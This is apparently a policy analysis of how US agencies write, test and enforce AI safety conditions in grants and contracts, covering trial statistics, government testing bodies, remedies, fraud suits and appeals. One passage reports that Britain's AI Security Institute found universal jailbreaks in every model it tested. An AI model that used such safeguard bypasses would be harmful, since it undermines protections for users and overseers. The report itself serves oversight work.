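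An agency that runs 300 trials to check a 1 per cent limit on failures will sometimes reach the wrong answer, whether it requires no failures or allows up to three. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent complies comfortably, but it would fail at least once in 300 trials about 78 per cent of the time, so the stricter rule would usually reject it. If the agency allowed three failures, which is 1 per cent of 300, a model with a true rate of 2 per cent would pass about one time in seven. More trials would reduce both kinds of error but cost more.

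Checking compliance requires the developer and the agency to agree on how to run and score the test. Suppose an award says only that "harmful responses on a standard hacking test" must stay below 1 per cent, and the model gives a harmful response to 0.5 per cent of attempts. The developer asks each of 300 questions once, gets one or two harmful responses, and reports that it has complied. The agency asks each question 25 times, because a real hacker would keep trying, and counts a question as failed if any response is harmful. If the attempts are independent, about 12 per cent of the questions will fail. Both methods fit the award's wording, but the developer's result is about half the limit and the agency's is about twelve times the limit.

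The developer and the agency could also disagree about whether to switch off the safety filters, or about what counts as harmful. Scale's new chemistry test, DualChem, has 600 questions about work that could have both good and bad uses. FedScoop reported that when Scale tried the test on about 30 models, their ratings of how serious the questions were differed significantly from experts' ratings. If the developer used a model to grade the responses and the agency used chemists, they could easily get different totals from the same answers.

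A better condition would specify the model version, its settings and whether the filters are on. It would also specify who chooses the questions, how many attempts each one gets, who grades the responses, how many trials are run and how many failures are allowed.

### The government testing bodies

The main American testing body for commercial AI is a small centre within NIST. Until 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that year, after the White House told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

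In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). The new agreements let the centre test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This helps testers find capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

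The centre also works with GSA on methods for testing AI tools before agencies use them (Washington Technology, *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools*, 2026). The work supports USAi, GSA's platform for trying out such tools. A poor result could put agencies off a product even if the vendor hasn't broken any contract.

But the centre is poorly placed to check many awards. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, Associated Press reported in November. It has also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the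 technology industry, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money. A developer facing a penalty could reasonably ask whether anyone outside the centre had influenced the centre's findings.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and isn't a regulator. It tests models and studies their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards, in every system it had tested. Finding one took about ten minutes of expert work for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The later model's safeguards were better, but a tester with only an hour would have missed their weakness. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly published a *Preliminary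 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

Neither body's findings automatically bind a developer. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American centre's agreements and standards as voluntary. An agency could make the findings binding by requiring in an award that the developer pass the centre's test before the next payment. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any award does this, because some important agreements, such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon, aren't fully public.

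The White House finalised a separate framework for testing the most capable models in August 2026 but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that a safety rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026)). An agency that wanted to use this framework in an award would have to show the developer the relevant parts before the developer signed. Otherwise, the developer could argue that it never had clear notice of the condition.

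### What the Federation of American Scientists asks for

Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 9 October 2026) proposes a more formal procedure for the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the National Security Agency helps write the classified tests of cyber capability, and its director decides which models exceed the threshold. Liu argues that nobody outside the government can catch a mistake in this process.

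Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to do the testing, but the NSA director would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and staff who do classified work, and their government contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers couldn't pay them. They would test each model in an isolated environment and keep the full logs and code versions. They would then write a classified report on the methods, results and limitations, and rate the model on each standard as "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined".

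These requirements would also improve the evidence for an ordinary safety condition. The code versions would help establish what the centre had tested, and the logs would let another expert check the grading. If the limit is 1 per cent, "undetermined" is the accurate description of three failures in 300 trials. The funder would still have to specify in the award what happens next, such as another 300 trials at the developer's expense.

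The proposed testers wouldn't be fully independent, because the Pentagon sponsors the research centres Liu names and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The Federation of American Scientists paper acknowledges that the centres "are not perfectly insulated", but considers them better than the NSA, which would be checking models against standards it helped write. The paper rejects CAISI as the tester partly because CAISI has too little money and too few staff to test enough models within the order's 30-day review period.

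The paper's rough estimate is $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. After the first year, each evaluation would therefore cost roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million. Even the lower figure is more than twice the median federal AI grant, so the testing would often cost more than the award. Such testing makes sense for a model that many agencies will use, or one that could do serious damage. For a typical university grant, an agency would have to rely mainly on documents and incident reports, perhaps with a few hundred trials of its own.

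## What a government can do about a breach

An agency that can prove a breach has to choose a remedy. In the United States, it can add conditions to the award, hold back money, refuse to cover certain costs, suspend or end the award, demand repayment, exclude the developer from future awards, or ask the Justice Department to sue for fraud. The mild remedies are quick and keep the project going, while the harsh ones need more proof and usually take longer.

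| Remedy | Source for grants | Source for contracts | Notice and chance to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra conditions | 2 CFR 200.208 and 200.339 | The contract's changes clause | Grants: reasons and any deadline for fixing the problem |
| Withheld payment | 2 CFR 200.339 | Inspection and payment clauses | Payment can resume after correction |
| Disallowed costs | 2 CFR 200.339 | FAR Part 31, mainly for cost-reimbursement contracts | The developer can object |
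| Suspension | 2 CFR 200.339 | Stop-work clause, usually up to 90 days | Grants: a chance to object. Contracts: no cure period |
| Termination for breach | 2 CFR 200.339 and 200.340 | FAR Part 49 and the contract's default clause | Grants: the agency considers extra conditions first. Contracts: usually at least 10 days to cure, except for late delivery |
| Termination without a breach | 2 CFR 200.340, within limits | FAR Part 49 and the contract's convenience clause | Notice, but no cure period |
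| Clawback | 2 CFR 200.346 | Contract terms and the Contract Disputes Act | A written demand, which the developer can dispute |
| Debarment | 2 CFR part 180 | FAR Subpart 9.4 | Notice and 30 days to respond. Corrective steps count in the developer's favour |
| False Claims Act suit | 31 U.S.C. 3729–3733 | The same statute | No cure period, but early disclosure can reduce damages |

The contract references may change, because the government was still rewriting the FAR in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems*. Agreements known as "other transactions", such as the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies, are mostly not covered by either set of rules. An agency that uses one should write its remedies into it, though the agency can still rely on the False Claims Act.

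### Extra conditions and withheld money

eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, the main federal rule on grant breaches, lets an agency impose harsher remedies only after it determines that extra conditions won't fix the problem. If the company building the software-writing model skipped its hacking tests before one release, the agency might require it to submit the results before each later release. The agency must lift such a condition promptly once the company satisfies it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

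The Pentagon has separate rules for grants to companies. Under *Enforcement*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a grants officer doesn't have to try extra conditions before taking other action, but the company must have "materially" failed to comply. Submitting a report two days late probably wouldn't count as a material failure.

Adding a duty to a contract is harder. Both sides normally have to agree to any change in a commercial contract. Under many other contracts, the contracting officer can order a change within the general scope of the work, but has to adjust the price if the change raises the contractor's costs.

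Withholding payment is often the most practical remedy because the agency already has the money and the developer has to pursue it. A grant agency can hold back payments until the recipient corrects the problem. Under a contract, the agency can refuse work that doesn't meet the specification and ask the contractor to redo it without extra payment. Refusing work is most effective when the contract makes passing the safety test a condition of acceptance. If the test appears only in a general clause on good practice, the contractor can argue that it delivered what the agency ordered.

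The agency can also disallow costs connected to the breach. Suppose the company spent $400,000 of its grant preparing the release it never tested. The agency could refuse to cover that sum and leave the rest of the grant alone. For contracts, this remedy applies mainly when the government reimburses the contractor's costs. It is of little use for an ordinary software subscription, because the agency pays a fixed price and never sees the vendor's costs.

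Once the agency starts one of these remedies against a grant recipient, it must let the recipient object and submit evidence (eCFR's *Opportunities to object, hearings, and appeals*).

### Ending an award for a breach

An agency can end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms, but eCFR's *Termination* requires the award to state all the grounds for termination "clearly and unambiguously". If the agency ends the grant early over a material failure to meet the terms, it must report the termination on SAM.gov, the government's website for award records. It does so after the recipient has used up its appeals, or after 30 days if the recipient doesn't appeal. Other agencies can then see the termination when the recipient next applies for money.

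Before ending a contract for default, the contracting officer usually has to send a cure notice, which gives the contractor at least ten days to fix the problem. Ten days might be enough to run a missed test but not to retrain a model that failed one. If the officer then ends the contract, the contractor can owe the extra cost of buying a replacement elsewhere.

An agency can end a contract over a breach even if the breach doesn't make the product work badly. In *AEY, Inc. v. United States*, an ammunition supplier had broken a clause against buying from Chinese military companies. *Shining Light on Loper Bright* (Bank, Dulgarian et al., 2025) reports that the Court of Federal Claims held that the Army could end the contract for default because the contract explicitly included the clause. By the same reasoning, an agency could end a contract if a developer didn't run safety tests that the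 contract explicitly required, even if the model had caused no harm.

If a court later finds that the contractor wasn't in default, the standard clauses treat the termination as one for the government's convenience. The contractor is then paid roughly what it would have received if the agency had changed its mind.

### Ending an award without a breach

Most federal contracts let the government end them at any time under a power called termination for convenience. The agency doesn't have to prove a breach or give the contractor time to fix one. It pays for completed work and reasonable winding-up costs, but not for the profit the contractor expected to make on the unfinished work. Courts rarely interfere unless the agency acted in bad faith or abused its discretion.

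Like GSA's right to suspend use of a model, this power lets an agency act when it only suspects a breach. But a developer that broke a safety condition still gets paid for its work, so the threat of its use gives developers only a modest reason to comply.

Agencies have no equally broad power to end grants at present. The rules let an agency end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", but only if the terms of the award include this provision. Since January 2025 agencies have used this wording to cancel billions of dollars in grants that didn't fit the new administration's policies. Twenty states, the District of Columbia and three governors sued. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the wording covers only the goals and priorities an agency had when it made the award (Talwani 2026, *Memorandum & Order*).

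Talwani reasoned that agencies must announce a programme's goals and priorities before anyone applies, which would be pointless if agencies could replace those goals and priorities the next day. She also noted that when OMB introduced the wording in 2020, it gave as examples projects that new evidence had shown to be ineffective or infeasible. Under this reading, an agency could list safety among the programme's goals in the funding notice. If later evidence showed that nobody could make the funded model safe enough to use, the agency would have grounds to end the grant even if the researchers had followed every term.

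The government has appealed, and in October it asked the judge to pause her ruling during the appeal (Lotshaw (2026), in *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*). OMB's proposed rewrite of the grant rules could make the dispute less important for future awards, because its broader termination power is modelled on termination for convenience, according to *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, from the law firm Wiley. The rewrite would also let an agency suspend any award for up to 90 days if it decided this was in its own interest, according to Akin's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*.

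Congress has delayed the change with a stopgap spending law, signed on 2 September, that bars OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026 (Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026)).

### Getting the money back

A grant recipient that receives money it wasn't entitled to owes that money to the government as a debt, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Collection of amounts due*. The government can subtract the debt from other federal payments to the recipient. Once a debt is more than 180 days overdue, the agency must refer it to the Treasury to collect this way (eCFR).

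To get a refund, an agency has to show that the recipient wasn't entitled to the money, which is hard. One missed test doesn't automatically make three years of salaries and computing an improper expense. Contracts also make recovery difficult, because the usual clauses let an agency reject work it has already accepted only in cases such as hidden defects or fraud. An agency that wants a refund after a safety breach should write that requirement into the award and state how much the developer would owe.

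Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US Commerce Department can recover the full subsidy for a semiconductor factory if the company breaks either of two promises. The first is not to expand its chipmaking capacity significantly in China and certain other countries for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. The second is not to knowingly do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations, or license that technology to them.

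The Act also includes a form of cure period. A company must tell the department about a planned expansion in one of the listed countries. If the department decides the plan would break the agreement, the company has 45 days to show it has dropped the plan.

Because the Act sets the sum in advance, the government doesn't have to prove how much the breach cost it. An AI award could likewise require the developer to repay the full amount if it released a model without the agreed tests. But a skipped test is harder to detect than a new factory, and full repayment would be excessive for a small mistake. The department also agrees target dates for each project and can recover part of the money if a company misses them. Partial repayment would be a better model for a late safety report.

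A government can also bargain away a clawback. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, partly in exchange for subsidies the company hadn't yet received. Intel said the deal would remove the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already been paid.

### Excluding the developer

Debarment excludes a company from new federal contracts and grants, usually for no more than three years. The 2025 order on biological research allows up to five. An agency can debar a company for fraud or for a serious or repeated failure to perform an award. The agency has to give the company notice, and the company has 30 days to contest the debarment. An agency can also suspend a company immediately while it investigates.

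Debarment is officially meant to protect the government, not to punish past conduct, so a company that has replaced the managers responsible for the breach and paid for outside testing has a good argument against it. Debarment also doesn't automatically end a company's existing contracts. An agency worried about a model in daily use would have to end the contract for that model separately.

### Suing for fraud

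The False Claims Act makes it unlawful to knowingly submit a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. A company that violates the act owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim. If the company reports the violation within 30 days of discovering it and cooperates fully, a court can reduce the damages to twice the government's losses.

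Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. This matters for AI because an engineer at a company is much more likely than an official to know that the company skipped a test.

A broken promise makes a claim fraudulent only if the false statement about it is material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts died after treatment at a mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required qualifications and supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid for counselling and other services without mentioning this.

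The Supreme Court held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out. By billing for specific services, the clinic had implied that properly qualified people provided them. But the Court also called the materiality standard "demanding". A breach isn't material just because the contract labels the term a condition of payment, or because the government could have refused to pay. If the government knew about the breach and paid in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that it wasn't material.

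The last point could defeat a case over an AI safety condition. Suppose an agency learns in March that the developer has skipped its hacking tests, but keeps paying until September because staff rely on the model. The developer can argue that the tests never mattered to the agency. But when *Escobar* returned to the First Circuit, that court distinguished between knowing that someone has alleged a breach and knowing that it happened, so an agency can usually keep paying while it investigates. Once it has confirmed the breach, it should withhold some of the money or explain in writing why it is still paying.

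Agencies can also state in the award that a term is material. Executive orders have done this for other subjects. Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* describes a 2026 contract clause on "racially discriminatory DEI activities" that declares compliance material to payment. A similar statement in an AI award would help establish materiality, but after *Escobar* a court would also consider how the agency had treated earlier breaches.

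A promise of reasonable efforts is harder to prove false than a certified test result, but vague wording isn't a complete defence. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a company's liability depends on what it actually believed at the time. If internal messages show that staff thought their tests were inadequate, the company's lawyers can't defend it with a more generous reading of the promise that nobody held when it signed.

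### The cybersecurity settlements

The government's enforcement of cybersecurity terms is the closest tested model for enforcing AI safety conditions. Since 2017 the Pentagon has required many contractors to protect sensitive information with the controls in a NIST standard, SP 800-171. Contractors assess themselves and submit a score of up to 110. In 2021 the Justice Department began using the False Claims Act against companies and universities that misrepresented their security.

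A Georgia Tech laboratory did sensitive cyber-defence research for the Air Force and DARPA. The government alleged that the laboratory had no antivirus software on its computers and networks until December 2021 and no written security plan until at least February 2020. It also alleged that the university submitted a security score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist (Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*). Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team brought the case and received $201,250. The university denied the allegations and settled without admitting liability, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025).

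Penn State's case covered 15 contracts or subcontracts with the Pentagon and NASA. The university had admitted in its scores that some controls were missing, but the government alleged that it gave false dates for fixing them and never carried out its plans (Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*). Promising to fix a problem can therefore be as risky as claiming to have fixed it. The same would apply to an AI developer that reported a failed test and promised to fix the problem by June, but never started work on it.

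| Developer | Alleged failure | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech (2025) | No antivirus software or security plan in one laboratory, false score | $875,000 |
| Penn State (2024) | Missing controls, false repair dates, cloud provider below the required standard | $1.25 million |
| MORSECORP (2025) | Reported a score of 104 when a consultant later calculated −142, and was slow to correct it | $4.6 million |
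| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | Missing controls on a system used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts | $8.4 million |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | Misrepresented its compliance in contracts with the Pentagon and NASA | $9 million |

These were settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Still, they show that the government can recover money over a safety-type term without proving that a hacker stole anything, though the lack of a theft may have reduced the sums. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin* (2024) notes that the Penn State agreement, unlike nearly all the earlier ones, doesn't mention restitution, and suggests that the government may have struggled to show actual damages. Georgia Tech paid even less, an amount that Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) found surprisingly small.

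None of these cases involved an AI safety condition. It is hard to know whether any agency has penalised a developer for breaching one, because agencies can add conditions or withhold payments without announcing it. Agencies have also had few opportunities to do so, because civilian grant notices rarely contain AI conditions and GSA's contract clause only went into new solicitations in October 2026.

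An AI case would also be harder to prove than most of the cybersecurity cases, because AI test results are so easy to dispute. The easiest AI cases to prove would be those in which a developer reported tests it never ran.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an agency promises the developer $20 million in four equal payments and discovers a serious breach after the third. It has paid $15 million and still holds $5 million.

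If the agency withholds the last payment, the developer loses $5 million. If the award has a full clawback, or the agency can show that none of the spending was proper, the developer also has to return the $15 million it has already been paid. Under the False Claims Act, the government could win at most $45 million in damages, which is three times the $15 million it paid. Penalties for three false invoices would add less than $100,000. The government couldn't normally collect the $15 million refund on top of the full $45 million, because money already returned counts towards the damages.

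The $45 million figure assumes that the government received nothing of value. If the developer delivered a working model worth $12 million, a court might put the loss at $3 million and the damages at $9 million. The total also falls if the first two invoices were honest, since only false invoices count toward it.

Courts sometimes disagree on how to value work done in breach of a side condition. In the Aerojet case, the company argued that the government had suffered no loss because the rocket engines worked. The judge refused to dismiss the damages claim before trial, reasoning that the government had also paid for secure storage of its data. An agency could argue this more strongly if its award priced the safety tests separately.

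Whether these sums deter a breach depends on the developer's costs and its chance of getting caught. Suppose the tests cost $2 million and the agency detects 20 per cent of breaches. A developer that cares only about money will skip the tests unless the expected penalty exceeds $2 million. The penalty therefore has to be more than $2 million divided by 0.2, which is $10 million.

| Remedy | Penalty | Expected penalty at 20% detection | Enough to deter? |
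|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the last payment | $5 million | $1 million | No |
| Recover all earlier payments | $15 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Treble damages, no value received | $45 million | $9 million | Yes |
| Treble damages on a $3 million loss | $9 million | $1.8 million | No |

Treble damages alone would deter this developer only if a court valued the government's loss at more than about $3.3 million. A settlement the size of Penn State's would have an expected cost of $250,000, far less than the tests would cost.

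Detecting more breaches would help as much as raising the penalty. At 40 per cent detection, the expected loss from a $5 million penalty would equal the cost of the tests, so even withholding the last payment would almost be enough to deter a breach. If detection did not improve and the agency acted on only half of the breaches it found, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, the value of the whole award.

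A real company would also consider its reputation and the chance of debarment. For a firm that depends on Pentagon contracts, debarment could cost far more than any sum in the table.

### Why agencies seldom cut funding

Agencies have traditionally been reluctant to end awards over a breach. Eloise Pasachoff, a law professor at Georgetown, examined the usual explanations in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, a 2014 article about grants to state and local governments. Cutting the money can hurt the people the programme is meant to help. Agencies may also feel they shouldn't overrule state governments, and their staff often see their job as supporting recipients and have little motive to punish them. Finally, recipients can complain to members of Congress, who may pressure the agency.

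Some rules limit when an agency can end funding. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can do so over civil rights violations only if informal means won't secure compliance (eCFR's *Actions available to EPA to obtain compliance*).

Apart from the concern about state governments, these explanations apply fairly well to AI. If an agency cuts off funding to a university building a diagnostic tool, patients may have to wait longer for it. An agency that uses one company's model every day would have to find a replacement and retrain its staff. The official who decides whether to end the award may also be the one who chose the developer.

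Pasachoff thinks that agencies should threaten to cut off funding more often. A threat can bring a recipient into compliance without the agency carrying it out, so the power can be useful even if agencies rarely use it. An agency can also cut part of the money, or hold it back for a few months, which does less harm to the people who depend on the programme. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on recipients believing that the agency might act. An AI developer that has seen ten others miss their tests without losing a payment is unlikely to take a warning seriously.

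Since she wrote, agencies have shown that they can cut funding quickly when their political leaders want them to. *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Education Department ended more than $2 billion of grants already under way in 2025, though courts often objected. Many of that year's cancellations across the government happened because priorities had changed, not because recipients had broken their terms.

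Cuts of that kind may weaken safety conditions, because a developer gains less from complying if it could lose the money anyway. In the $20 million example, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the agency will cancel the final $5 million payment for reasons unrelated to safety. The developer can then expect only $3 million on average even if it runs every test, so the threat to withhold the payment is two-fifths weaker.

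## How a developer can contest or appeal a condition

A developer can object to a safety condition before it signs the award, while it does the work, or after the agency penalises it. It has the most influence before signing, because the agency can still change the wording. Later disputes are mostly about money, and the developer usually has to keep working until they are resolved.

### Before the award

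A developer can comment on a draft condition, which takes little effort and can work well. Contractors' comments helped persuade GSA to narrow its AI clause to models that are a material feature of the purchase. Grant applicants get this chance less often, because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions, doesn't require agencies to invite comments on grant terms. A developer can also decline the award or negotiate its terms, which is easiest under an other transaction.

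A company that wants a contract but objects to a condition in it can protest the solicitation, the document in which an agency invites offers. It might argue that a duty to test every model it makes restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify. It can take the protest to the agency itself, to GAO, or to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases and other money claims against the government. It generally must file before offers are due.

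Contesting a condition with the agency is the cheapest option, but the company usually gets little more than a written decision. According to SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update*, the two sides rarely exchange information. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) reports that rules proposed in June 2026 would give agencies a 35-day target for deciding. GAO has 100 days to decide, and the agency normally can't award the contract in the meantime. Unlike the court, GAO can only recommend a change, but agencies nearly always accept its recommendations.

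A bidder can permanently lose the right to protest an obvious defect in a solicitation if it doesn't object before bidding closes. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, established this rule in *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007). Judges treat obvious ambiguities similarly in later contract disputes. If a contract requires "adequate testing" and the developer never asks what that means, a judge may adopt the agency's reading. If the ambiguity wasn't obvious, the judge is more likely to interpret the term against the agency that wrote it.

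Only companies that bid, or could bid, can protest. In 2025 the full Federal Circuit ruled against Percipient.ai, an AI company that said an intelligence agency had ignored its product, because Percipient wasn't an actual or prospective bidder for the contract. A developer that sells only through a reseller would have the same problem, even if the condition applied mainly to its model.

A developer can easily bring a challenge in the wrong forum. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals (CBCA) *Annual Report 2022* (2022) describes a New Mexico school board that sued the Interior Department in federal district court after the department denied its applications for contracts. The department told the court that the school board had to go to the CBCA first. Once the case was there, both sides agreed that the CBCA had no power over disputes that arise before an award.

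### During the work

Suppose the contract for the software-writing model requires a hacking test with 300 questions, and an agency engineer tells the company to try each question 25 times. The company should ask the contracting officer for a written answer about whether it must do this, because an engineer normally has no authority to change the contract.

If the officer confirms the instruction, the company can run the longer test and ask for more money, arguing that the agency has in effect changed the contract, which lawyers call a constructive change. This theory may work even for requirements that come from government-wide policy. Setty (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Revives Contractor's Suit Over Vax Mandate Costs*, reports that on 23 November the Federal Circuit revived a suit over a Covid-19 vaccination rule that the government had applied to a construction contract worth about $840 million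 and later dropped. The court found that the contractor had adequately alleged a constructive change, but didn't decide whether the government owed it anything. If a developer wins this way, the agency has to pay for the condition, but the condition stays in place.

Most companies begin with a request for equitable adjustment, which asks the agency to negotiate a new price or schedule. *Government Contract Claims 101* (Fuentes, McRitchie and colleagues, 2026) treats these requests as one of the main ways to resolve disputes over changes, delays and terminations. A request is less confrontational than a formal claim, but it doesn't start the legal deadlines for a decision. Under the standard disputes clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, interest starts only when the contracting officer receives a claim. A claim can ask for money or for an interpretation of the contract, so the company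 could use one to settle how many attempts the test allows.

The company has to keep working during the dispute. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Obligation to continue performance* distinguishes claims that "arise under" a contract, meaning that one of its clauses provides the relief, from claims that only "relate to" it. A request for a higher price after a change usually arises under the contract, while a claim for a breach that no clause covers only relates to it. The standard clause requires work to continue during disputes that arise under the contract, and an alternative version covers both kinds. The NASA FAR Supplement's *Disputes and Appeals* calls for the broader version when continued work is vital to national security, public health or an important programme, or when the contract covers other essential supplies or services that the agency couldn't practicably replace in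 time. Mondaq's *The Duty to Perform During Disputes* notes that commercial contracts also contain the duty.

A company that stops work risks losing its contract, even if it has a genuine grievance. Heroes Hire, a firm that supplied nurses to the Department of Veterans Affairs, had assigned the department's payments to a lender. The firm believed it had repaid the loan, but the lender disagreed and the department wouldn't pay the firm directly. The firm stopped supplying nurses, the department ended the contract, and the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals (CBCA) upheld the termination.

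The duty to comply with a disputed condition helps an agency that is worried about safety, because a developer that thinks a test is unfair still has to run it. But the agency could also use the duty to demand something that makes the model less safe, such as switching off a filter. The developer could refuse if the contract didn't let the agency give that order, but if a judge later ruled that it did, the refusal would have put the developer in default.

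### After a penalty

A developer that has lost money, its award or its eligibility can appeal. The forum depends mainly on the form of award.

| Award or action | Forum | Deadline | Standard of review | Available relief | Must work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, before award | GAO | Before offers are due | Whether the term is reasonable and lawful | Recommendation to change the term | Not started, and the award normally waits |
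| Contract, before award | Court of Federal Claims | Before offers are due | Whether the term is arbitrary or unlawful | Injunction or bidding costs | Not started, but the award may go ahead without a court order |
| Contract, after signing | Board of contract appeals | 90 days from the officer's decision | Fresh decision on facts and law | Money, interpretation, or conversion of a default termination | Usually, unless the agency has ended the contract |
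| Contract, after signing | Court of Federal Claims | 12 months from the officer's decision | Fresh decision on facts and law | Much the same as a board | Usually, unless the agency has ended the contract |
| Grant | Agency review or appeal board | Agency's rules, often 30 days | Agency's rules | Funding or disallowed costs restored | No general duty, but the agency may not pay new costs |
| Grant | Court of Federal Claims | 6 years | Fresh decision on breach | Mainly money | As above |
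| Grant | District court | Usually 6 years | Whether the action is arbitrary, unlawful or unconstitutional | Policy set aside, and sometimes funding restored | As above |
| Other transaction | Whatever the agreement names, then possibly the Court of Federal Claims | The agreement's deadline, and 6 years in court | The agreement's terms, then breach of contract | What the agreement allows, mainly money in court | Depends on the agreement |
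| Debarment | District court | Usually 6 years | Whether the decision is arbitrary or unlawful, on the agency's record | Debarment set aside | Existing contracts normally continue |
| Supply-chain exclusion order | D.C. Circuit | 60 days from notice | Whether the order is arbitrary, unlawful or unsupported by the record | Order set aside | Depends on the order |

### Appeals under a procurement contract

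The Contract Disputes Act sets out the steps, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*:

1. The developer sends the contracting officer a written claim within six years. If the claim is for more than $100,000, it must certify that it makes the claim in good faith, that its supporting data are accurate and complete as far as it knows, and that the amount is what it believes the government owes.
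2. The officer has 60 days to decide. For a claim above $100,000, the officer can instead use that time to name a later date. If the officer misses the deadline, the developer can treat the claim as denied.
3. The developer appeals to a board of contract appeals within 90 days of receiving the decision, or sues in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. If it does neither, the decision becomes final.
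4. The side that loses before a board has 120 days to appeal to the Federal Circuit.

A developer can skip the first two steps if the officer has terminated the contract for default, because the termination is already a decision on a government claim. The developer must still submit a separate claim if it wants extra money.

The later date the officer sets for a decision has to be reasonable. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA) once accepted eight months for a claim with many documents and issues. But it ordered an agency that wanted more than a year to move faster, finding that staff shortages were no excuse (PubKGroup's *Agency Was So Busy It Needed 13 Months*). In another case, the board let the contractor appeal at once because the agency hadn't properly explained why it needed up to six months (PubKGroup's *Agency Claimed Appeal Was Premature*).

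Boards and the court both decide the case afresh, so the officer's findings don't bind them. A developer that disputes a safety test can therefore bring its own experts to argue that the agency graded the answers wrongly. It gets only one good chance to do this. If a board's decision is appealed, the Federal Circuit can fully reconsider what the contract means by terms such as "harmful response". But it has to accept the board's findings of fact, including whether a particular answer was harmful, unless they have a serious flaw, such as a lack of substantial evidence.

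A developer's choice between a board and the court can limit where it brings later disputes over the same contract. In a 2026 case, Gilbane Federal sued in the Court of Federal Claims while the ASBCA was considering its separate appeal over the same contract. The court transferred the suit to the board, although the company had missed the board's 90-day deadline for that claim (Inside Government Contracts' *The Forum You Chose Yesterday May Control the Claim You File Tomorrow* (2026)). A developer that appeals to a board over one small test might therefore have to contest a later termination there too. But a developer with doubtful test records may still prefer a board, because the government can bring fraud counterclaims in the court but not before a board.

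Covington's *Top Five Trends and Takeaways* (2025) reports that the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA) upheld 67 per cent of the appeals it decided on the merits in fiscal year 2025, at least in part, and the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals upheld 61 per cent. These figures don't measure a typical developer's chance of winning, because they count a contractor that recovered a small part of its claim as a success and leave out appeals that ended before a decision on the merits. More than 200 of the ASBCA's 748 pending appeals were on hold that year, generally while the two sides tried to settle.

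The remedies are limited. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals can't order the government to reinstate a terminated contract, as it told a security company in 2025 (Arnold & Porter's *And The OsCDAr Goes To . . . The CDAcademy Awards* (2026)). It also can't grant emergency injunctions. A developer that overturns a default termination gets only the payment due after a termination for convenience.
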